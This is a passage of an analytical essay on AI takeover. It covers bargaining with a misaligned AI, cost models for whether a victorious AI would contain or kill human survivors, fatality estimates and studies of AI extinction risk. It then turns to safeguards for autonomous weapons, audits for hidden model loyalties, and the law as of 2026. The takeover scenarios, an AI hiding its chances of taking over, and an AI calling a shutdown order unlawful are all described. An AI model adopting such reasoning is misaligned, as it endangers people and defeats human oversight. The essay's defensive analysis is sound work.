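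Dai replied that scholars have not settled why wars happen, so their simplest model deserves little deference. He gave the example of an AI that puts its chance of winning at 99% while people put their own at 50%. With the costs from the island example, the AI would insist on at least 96 and people on at least 46, a total of 142 when only 100 is available. Dai thought war might even be the default, because so many departures from the simple model predict it. Barnett accepted that human irrationality could start such a war but did not consider war the likely outcome.

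They also disagreed about trust. Dai asked how people could know that an AI would not dispossess them once it grew stronger, or that a clever guarantee was not a trick. He expected people to consume much more than they produced, and noted that societies have often dispossessed or killed such groups, as communist governments did with landlords. This is the commitment problem again, and Barnett's point about the losses from war does not solve it. Those losses give the AI a reason to accept a deal today, but they may be much smaller by the time it considers breaking the deal.

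Barnett also argued that the models hold however unequal the two sides are, which seems to contradict Goldstein's remark about ant-hills. Both claims are partly right. As long as fighting hurts the stronger side at all, some deal is better for both sides than war. But that deal may offer the weaker side almost nothing, and even a small obstacle to negotiating, such as the time it takes, could hurt the stronger side more than the war would.

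Barnett would accept a future in which people received less than 1% of the world's income but lived well. That could happen if the economy grew enormously, but people would also need land and food in the meantime. A tenth of one per cent of the world's land is about the area of Bangladesh, one of the most crowded countries on Earth, which holds some 170 million people, or about 2% of humanity. Land and materials may also be most valuable to an AI early on, while it is building the industry its later growth depends on. It could give up less by promising people a great deal later, but they would have to rely on the promise.

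*Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs*, a research proposal, imagines an AI that is 99.9% sure it could take over and offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid the remaining risk. The proposal calls this a catastrophic failure of alignment, but still better for people than a fight they would almost certainly lose. Its case for earlier deals is more persuasive. An AI with a 20% chance of taking over could tell its developers so and accept a fifth of what was at stake. If the developers then revealed defences that cut its chance to 5%, its share would fall.

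At present such an AI would have good reason to keep quiet, because the developers could use its confession to shut it down and give it nothing. Under the proposal, each side would send a trusted AI delegate to negotiate in a sealed system, which would publish only the result and then erase the delegates' memories. By the proposal's own account, even the result could reveal information, and no single company can commit the resources of a civilisation. A company could still make small deals with its own resources and build a record of keeping them. Better security would also let the company offer less, because the AI would be less likely to succeed without a deal.

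After a defeat, people would have much less to bargain with. They could offer to stop sabotage, or to do work that the AI still needed. They could also threaten to destroy things it wanted, perhaps with hidden weapons, but an AI with copies and factories in many places might lose little. The threat would also be hard to believe if carrying it out would kill the people who made it. A device that went off automatically unless someone kept resetting it would make the threat more believable, but it would also give the AI a reason to find and disable it first, and a fault could set it off by accident. Giving in to one threat also encourages others. The research proposal raises this problem about threats from AIs, and a dominant AI might refuse to give in to people's threats for the same reason.

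### Resistance that bargaining does not explain

Fearon's model treats fighting as a loss, but some people want to fight. Someone whose children died in the general's attack may value hurting him more than anything he would agree to give. In the table, if revenge is worth 10 to the islanders, the minimum they would accept rises to 11, which is more than the general would give. He might do better to offer something other than wealth, such as a trial of the officers responsible, though he is unlikely to offer to stand trial himself.

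*The puzzle of war*, an explainer, lists irrational leaders and "unreasonable" preferences among the causes of war that the simple model leaves out. Tuck similarly distinguishes wars over things the two sides can divide, such as land, from wars over values, in which people care more about the goal than about its cost. Leaders often turn the first kind into the second by speaking of honour and sacrifice. In 1918 Field Marshal Hindenburg argued that losing would leave Germany no worse off than accepting everything its enemies wanted, and asked whether the people would fight for their honour to the last man. Germany signed an armistice that November, so such talk is a poor guide to how long a whole country will resist, though it may be a better guide to what a few hundred committed people will do.

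Some apparently hopeless resistance still fits the model. Fearon suggests that a small nation, such as Finland or the Chechens, may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. That makes sense if the conqueror may one day leave and consider coming back, but much less if its victory is permanent. Others hold out because an unexpected event might save them. In 1762 the death of the Russian empress Elizabeth brought an admirer of Prussia to the throne and transformed Frederick the Great's poor prospects. Survivors of an AI's victory might similarly hope for a fault in its software, even if they thought one unlikely. In the island example, each percentage point they add to their estimate of that chance raises the least they would accept by 1.

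Scattered groups pose a different problem, because no one can accept terms for all of them. Kecskemeti criticised the Allied demand for unconditional surrender partly because a victor that refuses to deal with any enemy leader may find nobody with the authority to surrender.

Suppose the 300 saboteurs in the island's hills belong to 30 separate bands, and each band has a 90% chance of accepting the general's offer. If they decide independently, the chance that all 30 accept is 0.9^30, or about 4%, but on average 27 would. The general could end most of the resistance by keeping his promises to those 27 and pursuing the other three. If he treated every new attack as a breach by all of them, the settlement would almost certainly collapse. To punish only the bands that kept fighting, he would need to know which ones had carried out each attack. If he couldn't identify them, a deal that most of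 the saboteurs wanted could fail.

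## Judging whether a dominant AI would go on fighting survivors

If the victor and the defeated do not reach a settlement, the victor alone decides what happens next. No AI has that much power today. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that current systems cannot make humanity lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

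Suppose an AI has won everywhere and can run its own factories and power stations. Scattered people survive, and some still want to fight. Whether the AI would keep attacking them depends on its goals, the harm they could still do, and what it would give up by leaving them alone.

### Four ways to treat the survivors

The AI could ignore the survivors, contain them, provide for them or destroy them. Containing them means keeping them in known places, away from weapons and powerful computers. Providing for them means supplying food, shelter and medicine as well, which may give them less reason to attack.

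Suppose the AI would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values if the survivors attacked successfully, and that they have a 2% chance of doing so if it ignores them. Ignoring them then means an average loss of 20. Destroying them uses 15 units' worth of machines, energy and time. Containing them uses 5 and cuts the chance of a successful attack to 0.5%, for an average total loss of 10. The table adds a guess for providing, and shows how the results change if the survivors start out less or more dangerous. All the numbers are invented.

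| What the AI does | Direct cost | Share of the danger that remains | Total if the chance starts at 0.1% | Total at 2% | Total at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | All of it | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Contains them | 5 | A quarter | 5.25 | 10 | 20 |
| Provides for them | 9 | A fifth | 9.2 | 13 | 21 |
| Destroys them | 15 | None | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The AI loses least by ignoring the survivors if their chance of success is below about 0.7%, by killing them if it is above 4%, and by containing them if it is in between. At 2%, the AI would switch from containing them to killing them if its direct loss from killing them fell below 10.

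Automation could cause such a fall, but it would make guards cheaper too. If the direct costs of killing and containing both halved, each option would total 7.5. If those costs kept falling at the same rate, killing would have the lower total, because containment would still leave a danger worth 5. Containment could keep its advantage only if guards also became better at preventing attacks.

Any value the AI placed on human lives would favour sparing them. If it counted the death of all the survivors as a loss of 20, the total for destroying them would be 35. It might also prefer providing for them to containing them. If a fifth of the people died under containment, say from hunger, the total for containment would rise to 14, one more than for providing. If the AI preferred people dead, their deaths would lower the total instead of raising it.

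The comparison leaves out uncertainty about the future. An AI that killed everyone could not undo that if it later needed human workers or wanted to study the species that built it. Containing the survivors keeps those options open, but the AI has to keep spending resources on it.

### Whether survivors would still be dangerous

The 2% matters most, and people who have argued about it disagree by many orders of magnitude. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why it might be high in *But why would the AI kill us?* People who had built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might be able to challenge the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this, especially as they would try to evade the monitoring. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* compares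 this motive with that of ranchers who shoot wolves to protect their cattle.

A rival AI would threaten the victor much more than ordinary sabotage would, because the rival might take everything the victor had won. If survivors cut a power line, the victor would only have to repair it.

But building a rival takes advanced chips, a lot of electricity and skilled people. The victor could destroy the chip factories and large data centres and leave the people alive. Survivors might hide some computers and copies of older models, so some danger would remain. Soares' argument is therefore a strong reason for an AI to take away people's industry and a weaker reason to kill all of them. One reader who replied to his post argued that guarding people would also take few resources, because several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. Guards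 that capable might bring the remaining danger close to zero.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares under the same post. He agreed that a fairly weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win, might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no other way to be sure people were harmless. But he thought that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources. At one in a billion, the average loss in the example is a millionth of a unit, so the risk from survivors would give the AI almost no reason to do anything about them.

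Both men could be right, each about a different period. A few thousand engineers could be a serious threat to an AI that had barely won and whose factories were still exposed. Thirty years later, the AI might have spread far beyond their reach. If so, survivors would be in most danger soon after the victory, and hiding for long enough might save them even if the AI's goals never changed.

### Deaths as a side effect

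Even if an AI never attacks people who pose no danger to it, what it builds could still kill them. Soares told Clearer Thinking, a podcast, that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". His post suggests that the AI could burn plants and animals as fuel, or surround the Sun with machines that collect its light, which would freeze the Earth. Christiano thinks it more likely that the by-products of very fast industrial growth would ruin the climate.

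The AI could prevent these deaths by building more slowly or by sheltering people, so the question is how much it would lose by doing so. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by roughly a month, which is very little for a project that lasts billions of years.

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would spare anyone just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he notes that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI to leave that light alone to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse to give.

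The comparison with Arnault shows that having enough to give is not a reason to give. It is less convincing as a prediction, partly because Arnault could not grant every such request, since giving $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion. An AI would have only one Earth to spare, although countless other small projects might compete for the same resources.

Christiano replies that a very slight preference for sparing people would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, helping strangers they hardly care about and honouring gods they don't believe in. An AI that had learned from human writing and had always dealt with people might easily end up with some weak preference about them. He adds that the preference could also be for people to die. Because sparing people or killing them would take so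 few resources, even a faint preference either way would decide the matter.

However, a small share of a vast total can still be large. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be one galaxy. An AI that valued its billionth galaxy as much as its first might not give one up for a species it cared about only slightly. It is more likely to do so if its other goals matter less to it once it has largely met them.

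Soares thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the goals its developers intend. In the discussion under his post, though, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. He expected such an AI to replace people with a version it liked better. He compared this to people preserving nature but changing it to suit their tastes, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. He and Yudkowsky similarly call caring about people in the right way "a narrow target" in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website.

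Christiano and Soares disagree less about whether an AI might have some concern for humans than about whether that concern would protect the people already alive. Soares also limited his post to a completely indifferent AI, and said several times that he was not trying to prove AIs would be indifferent. His example of horses supports either side, because their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, but those that remain are mostly there because some people like them.

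The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals of its own. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that the book barely defends this assumption. An AI that only answered questions or finished short tasks would have no reason to surround the Sun with machines, though it would also be unlikely to conquer anyone.

### An estimate of the deaths

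Ryan Greenblatt quantified these judgments in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and estimates that about half of the people then alive would die as a result, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts extinction only if everyone is dead within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but the notes show which assumptions most affect the estimates.

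He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. He therefore puts the chance that a small motive exists and works at about 70% (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that might not want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

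He then adds deaths from the takeover itself. If expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the fighting, including failed attempts by other AIs, to kill about a quarter of humanity, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. An AI might also kill most people afterwards because its hold on power was not yet secure, or it might spare them to keep human allies during the transition. AIs that actively want people dead add less to his estimate, with a 4% chance of extinction.

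Greenblatt lists three reasons why a small motive to protect people might fail. The AI might be so impatient that it won't accept even a month's delay. It might never get round to such a minor goal, as people and organisations often don't. Or several AIs might be racing one another. If their industries doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month to protect people would end up with half as much industry as a rival that didn't. Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares, who expects one AI to win quickly, does not expect long fights over resources.

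The most disputable number is the 85% chance that the AI has even a small motive to keep people alive. It depends partly on others, such as alien civilisations, rewarding the AI for doing so, which nobody can test. One reader of the notes accepted the argument's structure but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% cuts the chance that a small motive exists and works from 68% to 12%. People who agree about the technology and what the AI would give up by sparing humans can therefore disagree about whether most of humanity would live.

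An AI that provides for people might still not preserve the Earth. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive could boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. He estimates that preserving the Earth would take more resources than that, though still probably less than a billionth of those available.

### Reaching the last survivors

An AI that decided to kill everyone would have to find them all. RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, engineered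 disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

The team concluded that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 that exist, because people are too numerous and spread out. Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. A few hundred million tons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could get them produced without anyone stopping it.

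Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 8,000 groups of 100. An AI that found and killed 99% of the groups would miss 80 of them, or 8,000 people, still enough to revive the species on Vermeer's figure. A second search with the same success rate would leave about one group if the first had missed groups only by chance. But the missed groups would probably be the hardest to find, such as those living in caves, so the second search might miss many of them too.

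Those last groups would also be the least dangerous. A hundred people in a cave cannot build a superintelligent AI. Suppose that, of the 15 units of resources needed to destroy everyone, the AI would use 5 to kill the first 99% and 10 to hunt down the rest. If the remaining 1% had a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, leaving them alone would carry an expected loss of 1. The AI would then do better to stop at 99%, for a total of 6 units, which is also less than the 10 it would need to contain everyone. An AI that cared only about the threat might therefore kill nearly all of humanity but stop well short of extinction.

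Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is a serious obstacle to an early attack. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team concluded that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down.

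A dominant AI would already have overcome most of these obstacles, because it would control the physical systems, run without people and have little reason to hide. The study is therefore much more reassuring about an AI that tries to win by killing everyone than about one that has already won.

The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to take control. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and after which the Netherlands surrendered. The figure leaves out the soldiers who had died in the preceding days of fighting. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the rest, for example by searching the same mountains every summer for a century,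 so it would not need a pathogen that killed everyone.

The study also concluded that extinction was not plausible in its three scenarios unless somebody intended it. This does not contradict Soares, because none of the three involved a worldwide industry that destroys the climate as a by-product. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile or conscious. But they also argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain what would kill the survivors after AI wrecked civilisation, because people are scattered and can adapt. Repeated searches or an unlivable climate might do so, but Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for either. They treat a permanent loss of human influence as a separate catastrophe, which could happen even if everyone remained alive and well fed.

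### Weapons that nobody stops

Killing could also continue without anyone wanting it to. An automated force might keep attacking because the order to stop never reached it, because its software did not recognise surrender, or because nobody was left with the authority to end the mission. This could happen as easily after a human victory as after an AI's.

The Russian drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia without antennas could not have received an order to stop, but a drone like that soon crashes or runs out of power. A ground robot that recharges itself could keep fighting for years. If a general sent a stop order to 10,000 robots and it reached 99% of them, the other 100 would keep fighting. If a fifth of those wore out each year, about one would still be running after 20 years. If the factory that makes replacements also missed the order, the number might not fall at all.

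Recognising surrender is hard for software. A program may identify fighters by their weapons, their faces or where they have been, and surrendering doesn't change a person's face or past. Even rare mistakes add up. Suppose a former saboteur walks past ten armed robots a day, and each time there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the robot wrongly attacks. Over a year, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9999^3,650, or about 31%. Saboteurs who knew this might keep resisting rather than surrender, which would give the force a reason to go on hunting them.

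The mission itself may have no achievable end. A force ordered to fight until all attacks stop could go on for decades because one person was still committing sabotage with wire cutters. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a more general problem, which is that continuing can score better than stopping if a system's objective makes no allowance for an authorised interruption. For example, a force that scores a point for each armed person it removes has a higher expected score if it keeps searching, even if it has no hatred of the people it finds. They add that an incentive in a simple model doesn't prove that a real trained system would act on it.

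Landmines show all of these failures in their simplest form. Most mines can't receive an order, can't tell a soldier from a farmer, and go on working after the army that laid them has gone. Mines from the Second World War still lie in the Egyptian desert. Because mines don't move, people can mark a minefield and walk around it, but an armed robot could follow them and might also be able to get repairs.

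Japanese soldiers who held out after 1945 are a closer comparison, because they could move, choose targets and judge whether an order was genuine. Hiroo Onoda and his companions killed as many as 30 people on their Philippine island after the war ended. Onoda distrusted the surrender leaflets and might have held out even longer if his former commander had not been alive to relieve him of duty. Shoichi Yokoi, found on Guam in 1972, had known for about 20 years that the war was over but thought surrender was shameful. Thousands of islanders lived safely through those years, partly because the holdouts were few and short of ammunition.

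An automated force could have Onoda's problem and be harder to stop than he was. Its builders might make it accept only orders that carry a secret code, so that hackers couldn't disable it. If the people or computers that held the code were destroyed, nobody could send a valid order to stop or persuade the machines with newspapers or a familiar voice.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that switching off one AI system may not stop a wider process that runs on many machines. If survivors destroyed a dominant AI's headquarters, its weapons might keep fighting. The survivors might even have destroyed the only means of recalling those weapons.

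### A human ruler with an obedient force

A president or general whose machines obey him has the same four choices as a dominant AI, but the costs are different because he relies partly on what the defeated produce. If their taxes and work are worth 30 to him, killing them costs 45 in the example instead of 15. He will then contain them at every level of danger in the table except the lowest, where he will leave them alone. The value of their taxes and work to him falls as robots replace them in the docks and mines.

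A human ruler may also have more to fear from survivors than an AI would. One survivor with a rifle could kill him, while an AI with copies in a hundred places could lose any one of them and carry on. A ruler preoccupied with assassination might estimate the danger at 6%, compared with an AI's 0.1%. If robots had already replaced the workers, he would then lose least by destroying the survivors.

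A human ruler is much less likely to want everyone dead. He has a family and probably followers, and he may want people to admire him. His victims are more likely to be one region, one religion or his opponents' relatives. Human rulers have organised many such massacres, often out of hatred or fear that an AI might not share. According to a comment on the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, past genocides required control over the victims much more than advanced technology. A ruler whose machines did the killing would need no willing soldiers, so his wishes would matter more than those of any earlier tyrant.

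The same obedience would make it easier for him to stop the fighting. Human soldiers and militias sometimes go on killing after their leaders have made peace, for revenge or for loot. Machines that worked properly would stop firing within minutes of his order. Foreign governments could therefore try to end the killing by threatening one man, paying him or offering him exile. They could try the same with an AI, but they would know much less about its goals, and if it had won everywhere there would be no foreign governments left.

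A human ruler also ages, so survivors can hope to outlive him, which they could not hope to do under an AI that can copy itself. Whether the hunt for them ends when he dies depends on whom the machines obey next. A named successor can call it off. But a suspicious ruler may refuse to name one, because anyone who stood to inherit command of the force might be tempted to kill him. His machines could then keep carrying out his last order after his death, with nobody left who is authorized to cancel it.

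## Choosing safeguards for command, surrender and stopping

Nuclear states have long had to protect an overwhelming force controlled by a handful of people. Torges draws three groups of safeguards from their experience. "Integrity of command" makes weapons act only on genuine orders. "Containment" limits how much of the force one compromised node can reach. "Soundness of command" checks the orders themselves, by requiring several people to agree or by letting someone lower in the chain of command refuse. None is enough alone, because a hacker, a plotting general and a misaligned AI each get control in a different way.

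### Proving that an order is genuine

Many nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. A drone brigade could use digital signatures for the same purpose. The commander's computer signs each order with a secret key, and every drone checks the signature before acting. A hacker who breaks into the radio network without the key can block orders but can't issue them.

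Signatures do much less against the other two threats. A general planning a coup has a valid key, so his orders pass the signature check. A misaligned AI that plans missions may also have a valid key, unless its designers give keys only to people and require a person to sign the AI's major orders.

A drone can check a signature in a fraction of a second, but a person needs time to decide whether to sign. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported this worry from a September hearing in Washington. A commander can save time by signing once for a whole mission, but that signature doesn't show that the commander approved each target.

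The loss of reliability is probably the bigger drawback, because a lost key can make a working weapon useless in the middle of a war. US doctrine requires nuclear command to be "assured, timely, secure, survivable, and enduring", according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and a lock that improves security can hurt the other four. Armies may be tempted to weaken the lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years, but the Air Force denies it.

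To test the signatures, a hired team of attackers should try to make the drones accept a forged order, an order signed with a key that the brigade cancelled that morning, and a genuine order from last week that the team recorded and resent. The resent order is easy to overlook because its signature is real. The army should also pretend that the headquarters has burned down and see whether a deputy with a reserve key can still command the brigade.

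### Limiting what one node can reach

Containment is designed on the assumption that somebody will eventually capture a node. It protects against hackers, disloyal colonels and misaligned AI systems if the node they capture is too small for a coup, but not against a president whom every node obeys.

Forethought suggests keeping the ordinary chain of command and putting junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons. A general could then control many weapons only through the officers below him. The army would lose some speed and coordination, which are among its main reasons for buying a swarm. Forethought also wants several suppliers, using different AI developers, so that one corrupted supplier could not provide enough weapons for a coup. The army would then have to train crews, stock parts and fix software for each supplier's system.

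Some useful limits don't depend on software. A drone that can fly 80 kilometres and is based 300 kilometres from the capital cannot attack the capital, whatever its orders. A plotter could move it closer by truck, but people might notice.

Containment usually fails because separate units share a component that nobody recognized as a way to control them. Three brigades with weapons from three makers might all take updates from one server or maps from one database. To check for this, testers should assume that an attacker fully controls one node and count the weapons the attacker could command or disable within an hour. They should repeat the count for the update server, the map database, the navigation signal and each officer.

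### Checking orders from the top

Only soundness of command stops someone who already has lawful control of the whole force. American nuclear command largely lacks it at the top. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority*, an anonymous online summary, describes a two-person rule for launch crews, but the defense secretary, who passes on the president's order, cannot veto that order. James Schlesinger later said that in 1974, when he was defense secretary and Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, he told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual White House orders. This check had no clear basis in law.

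Torges attributes the gap to who benefits from each safeguard. Authentication and containment keep hackers and mutineers away from the commander's weapons, so the commander has good reason to pay for them. Joint authorization limits the commander, who typically has to agree to it first. The explanation fits the American case, though commanders have not always welcomed the other safeguards either. American generals resisted early nuclear locks because they feared the locks would fail in war.

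A leader may still accept limits that will also bind successors and rivals. Forethought similarly argues that even powerful people have reason to support strong protections while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. A legislature can also refuse to pay for the weapons until the government accepts the limits. It has much more bargaining power before the army has the weapons.

Joint authorization doesn't have to make a force less reliable. Suppose each of three officials has a 10% chance of backing an unlawful order and a 90% chance of approving a lawful one in time during an emergency. The table is based on these invented numbers and on the assumption that the officials decide independently.

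| Approval needed from | Chance that an unlawful order passes | Chance that a lawful emergency order passes |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of the three | 27% | 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 97% |
| All three | 0.1% | 73% |

On both counts, approval by any two of the three is better than approval by one official. The advantage shrinks if the president appoints all three and can dismiss them overnight, because they will then tend to agree with him. A better panel might include someone chosen by the legislature and a judge the president cannot remove.

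How much a delay matters depends on the decision. The Arms Control Association notes that leaders may have only minutes to respond to a nuclear warning but days or weeks in other crises. There is no time to convene three officials before shooting down a missile that is 40 seconds away. But an order to send a brigade into the capital, which is the order a coup needs, can nearly always wait an hour.

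Approval is worthless when people sign without checking. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, warns that this could happen with operators who must approve a thousand targets a day. Joint authorization should therefore cover a few large decisions, such as where the brigade may operate and against whom. An inspector can test this safeguard by adding a plainly unlawful order to a routine exercise without warning and counting the officials who sign it.

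### Letting machines refuse

Another way to keep command sound is to train military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it, as Forethought recommends. A plotter with the right key and the help of two officials would then still be unable to make the weapons fire on parliament. Testers could check this beforehand by giving the AI the order thousands of times in different wording, which nobody can do with a regiment.

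Machines would also refuse some lawful orders. If a brigade receives 2,000 orders a day in wartime and its software wrongly refuses one in a thousand, that is two a day. An army could tolerate scattered mistakes at that rate, but drones running the same model might all refuse the same order at once, perhaps during an invasion. An enemy could try to cause this by painting red crosses on missile launchers or sending the drones a forged court ruling.

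A misaligned AI could exploit permission to refuse orders. If it is allowed to decide whether its commander is legitimate, it can claim that an order to shut down is unlawful. Observers might not be able to tell an honest refusal from the start of a takeover.

A narrow rule avoids much of this danger. The machine may refuse to attack, but must immediately report its refusal to a military lawyer or judge outside the commander's control. It may not refuse an order to stop, hide what it is doing or use force against the person who gave the order. Machines that only stand aside will not defeat a corrupted minority that attacks, so the army still needs human units that can fight it.

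Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home. The weapons could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could put down a human uprising. Location is easier to check than legality, but a plotter might still call protesters foreign agents or feed the drones false coordinates. A lawful government facing an armed rebellion would also have to fight without some of its best weapons. Still, the rule looks worth adopting for a country with a capable human army, because it barely weakens defence against other states and forbids the use that coup plotters most need.

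No rule settles every constitutional crisis in advance. Forethought considers three ways for an AI to handle an unclear case: guess what the rule's author meant, predict what a committee or court would decide, or interpret the text itself. Each could be exploited, whether by the author, by the committee or court, or by someone who finds a loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to put a great deal of effort and computing power into finding strange cases before deployment, including absurd ones, and testing how the AI responds.

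### Developers' rules and hidden loyalties

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Forethought wants these documents to forbid helping with coups, getting around security or planting secret loyalties.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a rule of this kind. It lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies the same standard to requests from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector, but it should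 not lie, sabotage work or try to escape shutdown. This is close to the narrow rule for weapons. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it, so a military buyer cannot assume it applies.

OpenAI's Model Spec addressed the subject less directly in its 2025 versions. It ruled out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. It also told models not to enforce laws or morality on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing. Forethought, by contrast, recommends that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. OpenAI revises the document often, so a buyer needs the version that applies to the model it is buying.

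A published rule shows only what the developer says it wants, and a model with a secret loyalty might follow the rule perfectly until the day of the coup. Forethought therefore proposes auditing models for hidden goals. Ideally, the auditors would have full access, including to the history of changes to the training code. Different teams should control different stages of development, so that no executive can quietly alter all of them. The developer should also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several safe places. Checking the model against that fingerprint later would reveal tampering, but it can't show that the original model was sound.

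Auditors can practise on a model with a planted goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this in 2025, and three of four teams found the hidden goal. The team that failed could use the model but had no access to its internals or training data, which supports Forethought's demand for full access. The planted goal, exploiting flaws in a scoring system, may have been easier to find than a loyalty that appears only in a crisis.

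Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no comparable test, and that research into the inner workings of models does not yet give conclusive evidence. A government should therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to reject a system, but a passed audit as only modest reassurance.

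Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but it still expects them to help, partly because some would-be plotters will act only if they see an easy opportunity.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, including "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*. Under its 2023 text, which scholars were still using in November 2026, a weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. These rules are useful, but the Pentagon wrote them and can rewrite them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews by senior officials when there is an urgent military need.

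Congress has mostly asked for information. Its defence act for 2025, for example, requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Hands on the Trigger*, which calls for a "statutory floor", or legal minimum, for human involvement in decisions to kill. It argues that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where no human can step in if the AI goes wrong. The obvious place for such a minimum would be the annual defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. But a minimum of one person per attack would be a weak defence against a coup if the president could choose that person.

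International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons. Its review conference in Geneva ended on November 20, 2026, without agreeing to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. An expert group will instead draft a text by 2028 and recommend whether to make it binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the final document. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations.

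The United States had proposed a non-binding text, which it said states could apply sooner and update more easily. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes by majority, had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so without those countries it would not cover many of the armies that matter most.

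The expert group had agreed in September that states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets and where and how long they operate, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. The conference endorsed these points, but they are not a treaty. The ICRC wants more, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

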